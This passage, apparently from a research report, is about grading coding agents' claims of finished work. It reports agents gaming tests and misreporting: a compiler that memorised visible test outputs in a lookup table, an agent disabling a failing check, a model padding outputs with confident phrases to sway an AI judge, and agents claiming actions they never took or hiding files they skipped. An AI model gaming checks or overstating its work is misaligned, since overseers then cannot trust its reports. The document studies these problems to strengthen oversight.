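The panels still gave similar ratings to the capabilities they both rated. The levels diverged because one panel often had to leave a capability unrated when only the other panel had seen the relevant file. A study of agents' claims would therefore need to count "undecided" as a verdict. If it dropped every claim that either rater left undecided, the remaining agreement could look excellent even if the raters often differed on whether there was enough evidence to decide.

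Naik and colleagues also predict that raters will agree more when the evidence includes actual runs than when it consists only of documentation and code, but they have not tested this.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* is unusually open about the same gap in its own work. Stephanie Jarmak assigned the final evidence grades herself and reports no agreement figure, but she has released a random sample of 20 recommendations with her grades hidden so that others can grade them and compare. The handbook also describes an audit of 12 items, most of them recommendations that relied on a single source graded "strong". The audit lowered six of the grades because the source showed that a problem existed, or supported something close to the recommendation, but did not show that the recommended remedy worked. This is a familiar mistake, and such evidence would count as indirect under GRADE. The 12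 items were not chosen at random, so the audit does not give a general error rate.

### What makes raters agree

The medical results suggest settling what the claim means before grading the evidence. In the spreadsheet example, two overseers who interpreted "empty input" differently could give the same test different grades, because the test might cover all of one overseer's version of the claim but only part of the other's. Writing down the four cases removes that disagreement.

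Examples help graders with cases the written rule doesn't settle. The handbook recommends including borderline cases, especially ones on which experts first disagreed. The experts label a sample separately, discuss their differences, revise the definitions and try again on new items, because people who have just discussed a case will agree about it the next time. The handbook cites a team led by Cemri that did this with six annotators until kappa reached 0.88.

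Reducing the number of grades helps with only some disagreements. If the two raters who agreed on 80 of 100 claims merged medium and low into a single grade, they would resolve only the disagreements where one chose medium and the other chose low.

| Where the 20 disagreements were | Agreement after merging | Kappa before | Kappa after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 between high and medium, 10 between medium and low | 90% | 0.69 | 0.80 |
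| All between high and low | 80% | 0.69 | 0.60 |

Merging the medium and low grades removes disagreements about the line between them, but not disagreements about whether the evidence is good at all. The handbook favours a pass or fail grade when the decision has only two outcomes, because raters may use neighbouring points on a longer scale inconsistently. But an overseer with different thresholds for different kinds of change may still need three grades.

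Some parts of a grade can follow a mechanical rule. A program can look up who produced a log and whether it covers the delivered commit, so people have no reason to disagree about either. The line between medium and low in the worked example is much less mechanical, because it depends on whether the evidence "would probably have looked different if the claim were false", and two careful people could easily disagree about that. For bug fixes, an overseer could instead require the same test to have failed on the old version with the error the user reported. Anyone who runs the test should get the same result, as long as the test is stable.

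### Agreement without accuracy

If two raters disagree on 10% of yes-or-no verdicts, one of them is wrong each time, so their average error rate must be at least 5%. Their agreement on the other 90% doesn't put a useful upper limit on that rate, because they may both be wrong.

Mechanical rules make it easy to overlook that raters can agree on a wrong grade. Suppose a rule gives the claim "the task is done" a high grade whenever every test passes in an independent build system. Two raters following it would agree perfectly. But if such a system had repeated the 225 tests passed by the agent that uploaded its work to the wrong place, both raters would have given that agent's claim a high grade. Adding ten more raters would make the wrong grade look better established without correcting it.

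People can agree on a GRADE rating that predicts very little. Mustafa and colleagues found a reliability of about 0.7 for two trained raters, but in Gartlehner and colleagues' test, the grades were barely better than chance at separating findings that lasted from findings that changed. The studies used different material and different versions of GRADE, so the comparison is only approximate.

Low agreement is still a problem, because a grade that depends on who assigns it can't be relied on. To test whether a grading scheme works, an overseer should have two people grade the same claims without seeing each other's answers, then have someone check which claims were true using a method that neither grader relied on, such as held-out tests or a trial by the user.

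## Can AI models do the grading?

An overseer whose agents make thousands of claims can't ask two people to grade each one. AI models read long transcripts quickly and cheaply, so several research groups have used them as graders. An automated grader usually works in four steps:

1. It splits the work report into separate claims.
2. It finds the records that bear on each claim.
3. Ordinary software tests anything exact, such as whether a command ran or whether two numbers match.
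4. An AI judge, a language model that assesses another model's work, decides the rest.

Splitting a sentence lets each part get its own verdict, and it may also help graders agree. In *Between the Commits*, Leith (2026) found a related effect when two AI models sorted a user's instructions to a coding agent into categories. On 50 instructions that each contained several requests, agreement between the models (kappa) was 0.70 when they labelled each instruction whole and 0.79 when they labelled its parts.

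### Sauron, step by step

*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes a grader called Sauron. Sauron starts from criteria people wrote for the task, so it doesn't need to extract claims from the agent's report, but it carries out the other three steps in detail.

In their main example, a user asks an agent to track February's spending and update a report on saving for a house. The agent replies only that it has updated the report. Its work produced 51 recorded events, and the task has 30 criteria. One criterion is that the stored savings goal is $20,000, which Sauron can check in the final files. Another is that the agent looked up the user's bank account before it reported a total, which only the transcript can show.

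A small model first groups the criteria that need the same records. A larger model, the investigator, then searches the transcript and the final files. Each search returns at most 24,000 characters, so the investigator reads only selected passages. To check the total spent at Amazon, it finds $1,147 in the saved report and $1,832.48 in the account data the agent retrieved.

The investigator can't use a finding until Sauron has confirmed it. The investigator submits each finding with the location of its source, and software fetches that source. If the finding is exact, software compares the values. If it needs interpretation, a separate model call receives only the finding and the cited passage, because the investigator's reasoning might sway the answer. In the example, a finding that the agent emailed the report fails because there is nothing at the cited location.

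Every verdict the investigator proposes must cite at least one confirmed finding. If a criterion contains a word like "all" or "every", the findings must cover the whole set, so a test on one kind of empty file would not establish that a program handles all four kinds. A search that finds nothing doesn't prove absence, so to show that the agent never used a certain tool, software has to check every recorded tool call. With each verdict, Sauron saves a receipt that lists the findings and where they came from.

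When the budget runs out, Sauron marks any unresolved criterion as "unmet" and adds a note that evidence is missing. An overseer should keep that note, because "unmet" alone doesn't distinguish contradicted claims from undecided ones.

### How accurate Sauron is

Sanayei and colleagues tested Sauron on 2,586 criteria from 100 assistant tasks. Two people had graded each criterion independently and agreed on 95% of them, and a senior annotator settled the rest. The main measure was F1, which combines precision (the share of flags that are correct) with recall (the share of real failures that the grader flags):

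F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

With GPT-5.6 Sol, Sauron had a precision of 0.94, a recall of 0.97 and an F1 of 0.96. The best competing grader scored 0.92. The run cost about $298, or 12 cents per criterion. A judge that read only the agent's final response scored 0.65 and never exceeded 0.70 with any of the eight models tried, so a better model evidently doesn't make up for missing records.

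Even with the records, a grader can miss many faults. Sanayei and colleagues made 637 pairs of recorded runs. In each pair, one run had a planted fault, such as a claim about something the agent never did, and the other was a clean version. Sauron detected 97% of the faults and raised false alarms on 2% of the clean versions. A competing method that had the full transcript and the final files detected 74% and raised false alarms on 7%.

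They also tested which parts of Sauron mattered by removing them and measuring the effect on 860 criteria. Hiding the transcript lowered F1 by 0.15. Accepting the investigator's findings without confirming them lowered it by only 0.03 and cut the cost by 40%. Replacing the mechanical checks with a model made no difference, partly because few findings in this set were exact. Most of the benefit therefore came from examining the right evidence.

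Sauron's verdicts differed from the human verdicts on 65 criteria. All but three of these differences were about how to interpret the criterion rather than what the evidence showed. Sauron usually applied the criteria more strictly, for example by failing a criterion over one subclause when the annotators thought the agent had satisfied it overall.

Sauron is much worse at locating an error than at giving a verdict. On a separate set of transcripts with labelled errors, it identified both the type and location of an average of 44% of the errors in general research tasks, but only 10% in software tasks. If Sauron reports that a coding agent failed, an overseer may still have to locate the error.

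### Judges that trust a confident ending

Advani got much worse results from AI judges on the simulated customer-service conversations. He measured the judges by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the same as the C index that Gartlehner and colleagues used to test GRADE. Here it is the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one, so 0.5 is again chance. AUROC doesn't depend on how common false successes are.

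Advani tried five judge models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with five prompts. The best result was 0.64, from Sonnet 4.5 when he removed the agent's closing message. Sonnet scored 0.58 when he left the message in, and 0.63 when he gave it the official task specification, which the agent had not seen.

The closing messages seem to have misled the judges. Regardless of the real outcome, three of the judges scored completion 0.27 to 0.36 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the agent confidently claimed success than when it admitted trouble. In a small further test, Advani rewrote admissions of failure in a confident style, and the judges changed their verdicts in roughly 20–25% of cases.

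Simple text classifiers did better, with an AUROC of about 0.83 on tasks they had not seen. They count words and pairs of words, and learn from labelled conversations which ones tend to accompany false success. The comparison favours them somewhat, because the judges had no labelled examples. The classifiers also depend heavily on the vocabulary of one setting. A classifier trained on the airline and tested on the retailer, or the reverse, scored below 0.70, although 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new setting raised one of them to between 0.79 and 0.83.

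If an overseer reviewed the 10% of conversations that a classifier flagged as most suspicious, they would find 72% of the false successes, and half of the flagged conversations would be false alarms. In 1,000 conversations with about 70 false successes, the overseer would read 100, catch 50 and miss 20.

Advani reports that the best judge caught only 13% of false successes at the same flag rate, but that figure is not comparable with the classifier's. The published rates imply that false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's test set and about 45% of the judge's. Even a perfect judge would catch only 22% of the false successes in its set if it flagged a tenth of the set. The AUROC figures are the fairer comparison, and the classifier still scores higher on them.

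A classifier's flag is useful for deciding what to check, but it is weak support for a verdict. The classifier recognises conversations that resemble past failures and doesn't check whether this one failed. Its flag is statistical evidence, like using the Blue Bus Company's share of the traffic to infer whose bus was in an accident.

### FaithDetector

Yang and colleagues named their catalogue-based checker FaithDetector. The counts below, calculated from their published rates, compare it with the plain request to the same model. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful claims.

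| | FaithDetector | Plain request |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims caught, out of 484 | 421 | 289 |
| Faithful claims wrongly flagged, out of 1,872 | 42 | 78 |
| Recall on unfaithful claims | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |

In one report, an agent said it had built a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more items as the user scrolls down. The code loaded more only when the user pressed a button. FaithDetector detected this mismatch, but a model given the plain request did not.

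An overseer can use these counts directly in Bayes' rule. Of all the claims, 79% were faithful. That share rose to 96.7% among the claims that FaithDetector did not flag, and to 90.2% among those that the plain request did not flag. An overseer with a threshold of 0.95 could rely on FaithDetector for claims like these but not on the plain request, and one with a threshold of 0.99 could rely on neither.

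"Faithful" here is defined by Yang and colleagues' own labels. They also wrote the catalogue behind FaithDetector, and they acknowledge that the labels and the detector may therefore share errors. They left out claims they could not settle, which an overseer would still have to deal with.

Some apparent errors depend on the rule the annotators adopted. FaithDetector flagged the claim about the file that nobody had looked for after running the installation command `npm install`. This counted as a false alarm only because the annotators accepted the claim, and a stricter team could have counted it as a correct detection.

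### Why the two results differ

Macro-F1 and AUROC are different measures, so the difference between 0.65 and 93% doesn't measure progress. Still, FaithDetector clearly did well and Advani's judges clearly did badly. Several differences between the studies could explain this.

FaithDetector used a much newer model, GPT-6 Astra, which reached a macro-F1 of 80% even with a plain request. This suggests that newer models account for part of the gap.

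The catalogue probably helped too. FaithDetector scored 12.64 points higher than the plain request, with a 95% confidence interval of 9.71 to 15.49, although the two also differed in other ways. But checklists don't always help. Advani gave his judges one with five completion criteria, and Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.576 both with and without it.

The most important difference may be whether the graders could see the evidence that settled each claim. Advani took his labels from the simulated company's database, which the judges could not inspect, so they had to infer from a conversation whether the right refund had gone through. Yang and colleagues labelled claims by reading the same kind of transcript that FaithDetector read, and they kept only the claims that the transcript could settle. Sauron's results fit this explanation, since it could inspect the final files and also did well.

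Running the same judge on both collections would help separate these explanations, but neither study did so. In the meantime, an overseer should treat FaithDetector's score as a measure of how well it detects unsupported claims. A judge that reads only the transcript will usually pass a false claim that the transcript supports.

### Marking the close calls

A yes-or-no verdict doesn't show whether the case was easy for the judge. The researchers who screened 8,600 coding sessions for overselling added a way to record this. Their judge, Claude Opus 5, used a written rubric to collect the agent's claims about the state of the work, look for the evidence behind each one, and test the claim against that evidence. It then excluded things that don't count as overselling, such as clearly labelled estimates. It had to write out this analysis before giving a verdict.

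The rubric settles several questions that graders might otherwise answer differently. A caveat excuses the agent only if it names the specific gap, so a general invitation to report problems doesn't excuse an agent that never ran the tests. A later correction doesn't cancel an earlier false claim.

The judge also had to mark a verdict as a "tough call" if its conclusion changed during the analysis, or if the arguments on each side were about equally strong, so that repeated judging would split roughly in half. The "Verified working" menu link was a tough call because the agent had never seen the page but had written the link itself, and the neighbouring checks were real. An overseer could send such cases to a person. Running the judge several times and counting the verdicts would test more directly whether a case is close, because it doesn't depend on the judge's assessment of its own uncertainty.

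A second model from another company, GPT-5.6 Sol, reviewed every case that the judge had called severe. It wrote the strongest argument that no overselling had occurred, then decided whether to overturn the verdict. This kind of review can only remove accusations, which suited researchers who wanted to avoid overstating the number of severe cases. For an overseer deciding whether to accept work, the bigger risk is accepting a false claim, so the second model should argue against verdicts of "supported" instead.

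### Can a model judge how strong evidence is?

Grading evidence as high, medium or low takes more than a yes-or-no judgment, because the grader has to decide how strongly incomplete evidence supports a claim. Two studies in fields other than software suggest that models have difficulty with this.

In *Evidence-Ledger Adjudication for Claim-Evidence Traceability*, Chen, Yu and Wang (2026) gave an AI agent 2,335 claims from fact-checking, climate and science collections, each with a packet of evidence. For each one, the agent chose one of four labels and wrote a short reason. Its labels matched the collections' own on 67.6% of the claims. Labeling every claim as supported would have matched 38.5%, and a classifier based on word counts matched 38.3%, so the kind of program that worked well on Advani's conversations was little use for comparing a claim with its evidence.

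| Correct label | Claims | Share the agent labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence contradicts the claim | 622 | 81% |
| Evidence is missing | 621 | 69% |
| Evidence supports the claim | 900 | 67% |
| Evidence is mixed | 192 | 23% |

The agent did worst on mixed evidence, the closest of the four to a medium grade. Chen and colleagues sent every claim that the agent did not label as supported back to the author for review. These included 1,270 of the 1,435 claims with a problem and 295 of the 900 sound ones. Of the 770 claims not sent back, 165 (21%) had a problem. Transcripts often contain more exact evidence than a climate debate, so a grader of agents' claims might do better.

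Medical evidence was even harder for models to grade. In *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, Tayebi Arasteh (2026) asked 22 openly available models to rate the evidence behind clinical claims as high, moderate, low or very low. Six could not give usable answers. The median accuracy of the rest was 22.2%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing among the four grades.

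Tayebi Arasteh then trained a simple statistical model to predict the grade from each language model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it reads a claim. The median accuracy was 47.1%. Most of the signal came from the claims' wording, so this result doesn't establish that the language models encode the strength of the evidence but leave it out of their answers. A text classifier that didn't use the language models predicted the grades better, with an AUROC of 0.79 against a median of 0.72 for the activation-based model. When he trained the activation-based model on two grading systems and tested it on a third, its AUROC fell to 0.52.

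The language models were given only the claims, not the studies behind them, so this did not test whether a model can apply GRADE, which starts from the studies. Many of the reference grades were also rough, because trials were ranked by an automatic risk-of-bias score. The study does show what can happen when someone asks a model for a grade without giving it the evidence. An overseer would make the same mistake by pasting "the bug is fixed" into a chat and asking how well supported the claim is.

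### When the judge and the agent make the same mistake

A judge's average accuracy can overstate its value if the judge tends to make the same mistakes as the agent, a problem known as correlated errors. For example, if an agent takes "empty file" to mean only a file with nothing in it, a judge built on the same model may well do the same and find the agent's claim fully supported.

They also limit what a second judge can add. Let *q* be the share of false claims that each of two judges misses, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses. The share that both miss is:

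*q*² + ρ*q*(1 − *q*)

FaithDetector missed about 13% of unfaithful claims. For two judges with that miss rate, the formula gives:

| Correlation between misses | Missed by both, per 1,000 false claims |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 17 |
| 0.5 | 73 |
| 1 (identical) | 130 |

A second judge adds nothing if it misses exactly the same false claims as the first. To estimate the correlation between their misses, an overseer needs a set of claims that someone has checked by other means. The overseer can then count how often both judges pass a false claim.

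A judge may also favour text written by its own model. Sanayei and colleagues cite earlier research that found this, but they did not test systematically whether graders favour agents from their own model family. The agent in their assistant tasks was always Claude Opus 4.8.

Leith had Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each score about 3,900 statements that Claude had made while building a 21,000-line program. For each statement, a script first gathered evidence by running code and searching the project's history. Sonnet 5 could then collect more as needed, but about 60% of the statements required no more evidence.

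| Claude's statements | Accurate according to Claude | Accurate according to GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Simple facts | 94.3% | 94.4% |
| Explanations of how code works | 91.1% | 89.5% |
| Diagnoses of a problem's cause | 89.3% | 90.5% |

Claude was no more lenient overall than its competitor, and Leith found no evidence that it favoured its own output. But he had repeatedly revised the scoring rules after studying where the two judges disagreed, which would tend to bring their scores closer together. The statements also all came from one project.

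Agreement between the judges cannot reveal a mistake that both make. Models from different companies may learn from much of the same text, so using a competitor's model probably reduces shared errors without eliminating them. Leith therefore had a person check 400 of the verdicts, half of which had found a fault. The person agreed with 93.3% to 98.2% of them, depending on the type of statement. This is better evidence of accuracy than agreement between the two models, although the person was checking existing verdicts rather than scoring the statements from scratch.

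Mechanical checks are valuable here even though they did not raise Sauron's score. A program that compares $1,147 with $1,832.48 gets the same answer whichever model wrote the report and however persuasive the wording is. But someone still has to choose what the program compares. If the agent's own model makes that choice, it may test only the empty file, and the check will work as designed but miss the misunderstanding.

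## What happens when agents learn which evidence earns a high grade?

A grade is informative only while bad work rarely produces good evidence. In the earlier example, a fix that passed the check had a 98% chance of being real when 5% of failed fixes also passed, but only a 72% chance when 90% did. An agent that learns to get its failed fixes past the check can raise that rate from 5% to 90%, while the check and the wording of the grade stay the same. The label "medium: 170 of 200 such claims were true" also goes out of date if the claims were counted before agents had anything to gain from a medium grade.

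This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure tends to stop being a good measure when it becomes a target. Grades become targets most directly in reinforcement learning, where a grader scores a model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. An agent can also work towards tests that it sees during a task. An overseer who runs several agents and keeps the best-graded result selects for high grades too, even if the agents weren't aiming for them. The Supreme Court distrusted the engineer's statement in *Palmer v. Hoffman* because its main use was in a lawsuit, and an agent's records deserve similar suspicion once a good grade earns a reward.

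### Three routes to a better grade

Suppose an agent has not fixed a bug but would gain from a high grade. It can choose favourable evidence, for example by running five tests and reporting only the two that passed. It can produce weak evidence that looks strong, such as a new test that would pass even if the bug were still there. Or it can falsify the records, so that the grade is based on events that never happened.

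Only falsification requires a false record. The other two routes remain possible when the log is complete and accurate, and neither requires any intent to deceive. For example, an agent that stops testing as soon as it sees a pass has selected its evidence.

### What trial registration fixed

Medical researchers call the first route selective outcome reporting. A trial may measure many outcomes, such as deaths, heart attacks and blood pressure. If a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of seeming to help on any one outcome, and the outcomes are independent, a trial with 20 outcomes has a 40% chance of finding at least one apparent benefit. Registration is meant to stop researchers from presenting the outcome that looked good as the one they set out to test. They publicly record the main, or primary, outcome before the trial starts, so readers can later check whether it changed.

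*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large, US government-funded trials of heart drugs and supplements. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 was registered in advance, and 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. All 25 later trials were registered in advance, and only two (8%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. But 12 of the 25 found a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure, which the researchers might have presented as the main result if they had not already committed to a different primary outcome.

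This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes may have contributed, such as a shortage of effective new heart drugs. Kaplan and Irvin ruled out one other explanation, that later trials compared drugs with stronger alternatives, because the share of trials using placebos hardly changed. In psychology, *Preregistration in practice* compared studies that had registered their plans with similar unregistered ones, and did not find fewer positive results among the registered studies. The benefit of registration is therefore less certain than the heart trials alone suggest.

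Many researchers also depart from what they registered. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023) pooled the results of earlier checks and estimated that 29% to 37% of studies had a discrepancy in a primary outcome and 50% to 75% had one in a secondary outcome. Some researchers may have disclosed and justified their changes, but many of the checks did not record whether they had.

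Other registrations are too late or too vague to check results against. *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome* examined 559 published trials and excluded 170 because they were unregistered, were registered only after they ended, or had no clearly described primary outcome. Of the remaining 389 trials, 130 changed at least one primary outcome, most often by leaving it out or no longer labelling it as primary.

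Journals could catch such changes by comparing each paper with its registration, but they often don't. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked new trials in five leading journals and sent correction letters about 58 of them. *Influence of peer review on the reporting of primary outcome(s)* reports that the 67 trials they checked were missing 354 planned outcomes and had added 357 new ones without explanation. The 2023 review also describes a trial that tested sending peer reviewers the registration details and found no effect.

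An overseer has an easier job than a journal editor, because software can compare an agent's results with a list of required checks and flag any missing ones. But someone has to write the list before the work starts. An agent that writes its test plan after seeing the results can leave out checks that went badly, just as researchers can leave out outcomes when they register a trial after it has ended.

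Agents already leave out unfavourable facts. In the file-review tests by Smyth and colleagues, the three GPT-5.6 models gave 205 misleading reports. In 99 of these, the agent never claimed to have read everything but did not mention the files it had skipped.

### Good scores on visible tests

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured the second route, weak evidence that looks strong. (These are not the Zhao and colleagues who wrote about auditable claims.) The study asked coding agents to build 30 programs, ranging from a reader for a common data format (about 1,500 lines of code) to the core of an operating system (about 110,000). The agents could see tests that tried each feature separately, but not a held-out set that tried the same features in combination. For a database, a visible test might join two tables or group some rows, while a held-out test would do both in one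 request.

The written specification covered these combinations, so a correct program should pass both sets. The researchers measured the difference:

gap = visible pass rate − held-out pass rate

The agents scored close to 100% on the visible tests in most settings, but their scores on the held-out tests varied widely. Claude Code's average gap between the two scores was 43 to 48 percentage points, depending on how the surrounding software searched for solutions. Larger programs tended to have larger gaps, although size was only a rough predictor. The 90th-percentile gap, which only a tenth of runs exceeded, grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program size.

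The most extreme case involved a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run. The agent stored the correct outputs for the visible tests in a 2,900-line lookup table. This version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. An earlier version from the same run was a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search software selected the lookup table because it scored better on the visible tests, and an overseer who kept the best-graded of several attempts would have made the same choice.

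Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, the agent had built features that worked separately but failed together, as in a database program that passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap between the two scores "reward hacking", the usual term for raising a score without doing the intended work. That seems too broad, because combinations of features are harder to get right and an honest programmer could also leave a gap. The program is unfit for use either way, but the cause matters to an overseer deciding how far to trust the agent in future.

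Adding visible tests did not reliably help. Tests of combined features cut the database's gap from 35 points to 9, but a richer set of tests increased the compiler's gap by 25 points. Giving agents more attempts did not reliably close the gap either.

CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), used an AI tool to search transcripts of its own agent tests for clear cases of cheating, and people confirmed each successful case. Of 498 bug-fixing tasks, OpenAI's o4-mini passed five with changes that satisfied the tests but would not have worked as real repairs. In one, a check inside the program failed under certain conditions, and the agent disabled the check instead of correcting the data that caused the failure. The worked example of grading guarded against such changes by also specifying what the program should do instead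 of crashing. Successful cheating was fairly rare on most of CAISI's tests, though attempts were much more common, and the tool may have missed some cases.

### Reports that please the grader

Agents can also raise a grade by changing how they describe a result. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a language model that simulates the software an agent uses by predicting what it would return in response to a command. An AI judge scored these predictions during training, and the model learned to insert phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" and to repeat key terms from the judge's instructions. Its scores rose even though its predictions did not improve.

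The model was simulating tool output, not reporting on its own work, but a judge swayed by confident language would encourage the same habit in an agent. The developers responded by basing a tenth of the combined reward on checks by ordinary software. They also had the judge require an exact match wherever there was one right answer, and hid the model's reasoning from the judge.

Some judges are harder to fool. Yang and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which persuasive answers that contained nothing about the task won less than 1% of comparisons with GPT-4's answers. An overseer can run a similar test by giving the judge a report that contains many assurances but no evidence.

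OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that an earlier model, o3, sometimes claimed to have taken actions it had not taken or completed tasks it had not finished. The card links these false reports to reinforcement learning with fallible graders, which models can learn to trick because success earns a high reward. The card doesn't separate this cause from others, such as deceptive text in the training data.

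To counter the problem, OpenAI gave GPT-5's reasoning model tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded it for admitting that it could not complete them. For example, some coding tasks required network access that the model did not have, and in others a tool returned only errors. The table gives the share of responses that OpenAI classed as deceptive.

| Setting | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
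| Coding tasks with an obstacle | 47% | 17% |
| Web browsing with broken tools | 61% | 11% |
| Questions about a missing image | 87% | 9% |
| Sample of everyday conversations | 4.8% | 2.1% |

These are large reductions, but the later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete file reviews. This may be because OpenAI's training involved tasks the model could not complete, while Smyth and colleagues set tasks the agents could have finished. An agent that has learned to report a broken tool may not have learned to report that it stopped early. Smyth and colleagues did not test o3, so their results don't show whether the training helped with incomplete reviews.

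Training may also teach a model when honesty earns a reward without making it more honest in general. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues tested this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), using versions of o3 that OpenAI had saved at different points in a training run. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that the task required.

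| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The later version's honesty depended much more on what it had learned about the grader. All these versions came from a run without safety training, so the figures don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. They do suggest that under a grading scheme, an agent of this kind might report accurately on tests, which it expects someone to check, and overclaim about causes, which people check less often. An overseer should therefore sometimes check kinds of claims that the scheme doesn't normally cover.

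### How many claims to audit

An overseer doesn't have to check every claim if the checks are frequent enough to make overclaiming unprofitable. Suppose that a false claim gains the agent *g* when the overseer accepts it and costs it *L* when the overseer catches it, while admitting failure earns nothing. If the overseer catches the claim with probability *p*, its average payoff is:

(1 − *p*)*g* − *pL*

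This is below zero when:

*p* > *g* / (*g* + *L*)

With *g* = 1 and *L* = 4, the overseer has to catch more than 20% of false claims. If a check catches 80% of the false claims it examines, the overseer has to audit more than 0.20 / 0.80, or 25%, of all claims. The next table gives this threshold for other values.

| False claims the check catches | Audits needed if *L* = 4 | Audits needed if *L* = 9 |
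|---|---|---|
| 80% | 25% | 12.5% |
| 40% | 50% | 25% |
| 20% | 100% | 50% |
| 10% | No share is enough | 100% |

A figure of 100% means that even auditing every claim would only make the agent break even.

An overseer can raise the penalty instead of auditing more claims, but a larger penalty also increases what an agent gains by avoiding detection. Suppose an overseer raises *L* to 9 and audits 15% of claims, and the agent learns to make false claims that the check catches only 20% of the time. The overseer now catches 3% of them, and each false claim earns the agent 0.97 − 0.27 = 0.70 on average. OpenAI has warned of this effect in its own work. In a passage quoted in Futurism's *Coming Out of Alignment*, it says a major danger of training a model not to scheme is teaching it to scheme more covertly.

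The model also assumes that the agent's behaviour follows its average reward, that the agent can't predict which claims the overseer will audit, and that *g*, *L* and the detection rate are the same for every claim. None of these assumptions is likely to hold exactly. The detection rate is especially doubtful, because published rates such as FaithDetector's 87% come from reports by agents that, as far as anyone knows, had not trained against that detector. If developers used it as a grader in training, its detection rate would probably be lower.

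The penalty also has to affect the agent. During training, it can be a lower score, but once an agent is in use, catching a false claim changes its incentives only if the result is used in later training. Penalties don't prevent honest mistakes, such as misunderstanding what counts as an empty file, although audits still find some of them. If the check wrongly flags true claims, agents are also penalized for accurate reports, which may teach them to hedge everything.

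### What the defences cost

Each defence closes some routes and leaves others open.

| Defence | Route it mainly closes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Checks fixed in advance | Choosing favourable evidence | Planning, and a way to approve justified changes |
| Held-out tests | Weak evidence that looks strong | Writing, hiding and replacing tests |
| Independent records | Falsified records | Separate logging from the start |
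| Random re-runs | Parts of all three | Computing time and a clean environment |
| A cap on self-produced evidence | Falsified records | Honest agents face the same cap |
| Credit for admitting failure | None, but it weakens the motive | Agents may give up too soon |

Fixing the checks in advance prevents an agent from dropping the ones it fails, but it also shows the agent what to aim for, so the overseer needs held-out tests as well. The overseer also has to control the checks. Several models in CAISI's bug-fixing tasks edited the test files, but this had no effect because the scoring system restored the originals before grading, which is one of the easiest protections to add.

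Held-out tests take more work. The SpecBench programs averaged 93 held-out tests each, compared with 59 visible ones. Held-out tests must not check for anything the specification left out, or honest agents will fail them. They also become less useful over time, because an agent that gets its score back after every attempt can gradually adapt to tests it has never seen. And they cover a limited number of cases. Zhao and colleagues warn that a small gap doesn't prove a program correct, and they cite a study called EvilGenie in which AI judges detected reward hacking better than held-out tests did.

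Keeping the tests secret is harder when agents have internet access. CAISI found that GPT-5 solved three security challenges by looking up answers that people had posted online. Højmark and colleagues also cite an evaluation by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, in which GPT-5.6 Sol looked for information about a task's hidden tests.

An independent record can reveal falsified entries and tests that the agent ran but left out of its report. It can't show whether the tests were any good. The lookup-table compiler would have left a genuine log and passed a re-run of the same visible tests. A re-run reveals more when the overseer varies the inputs, but some work, such as a payment, can't be repeated safely.

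AgentStripes guards against fabricated test records by repeating some tests and capping the grade that such records can earn. When developers submit records of their own test runs, Naik and colleagues require a list of digital fingerprints that ties the records to the released code, and the assessor repeats a random sample of the runs where possible. Records that fail these checks count only as documentation. An undetected fabrication can take an agent no higher than four of the seven stripes, because the higher levels require tests that others can repeat or run themselves.

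The penalty looks weak by the standard of the audit model, though. In the AgentStripes score, a developer's test run usually earns a credit of 0.85, compared with 0.70 for code alone. If an assessor rejects a fabricated run but the code still supports the rating, the developer appears to fall back to 0.70, the same credit an honest developer would get without a run. Apart from any harm to the developer's reputation, *L* is then about zero, and the developer can expect to gain from fabrication unless the assessor always catches it. A stronger rule would reduce the credit for everything else the developer had submitted.

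AgentStripes also requires developers to repeat each test scenario at least five times and pass every time. A safeguard that works 60% of the time has only an 8% chance of passing five times in a row. But a developer who ran 20 batches of five would have about an 80% chance of getting at least one perfect batch to submit. Preventing this kind of selective reporting, which trial registration was also meant to do, requires a record of every batch.

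Credit for admitting failure makes honesty a better alternative to overclaiming. If an honest admission earns *h*, the condition in the audit model becomes:

*p* > (*g* − *h*) / (*g* + *L*)

With *g* = 1, *L* = 4 and *h* = 0.5, the overseer has to catch only 10% of false claims, which lowers the required audit rate from 25% to 12.5%. This kind of training may also carry over to other situations. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of November 2025* describes research in which models trained to report their own errors also became more likely to admit hidden objectives.

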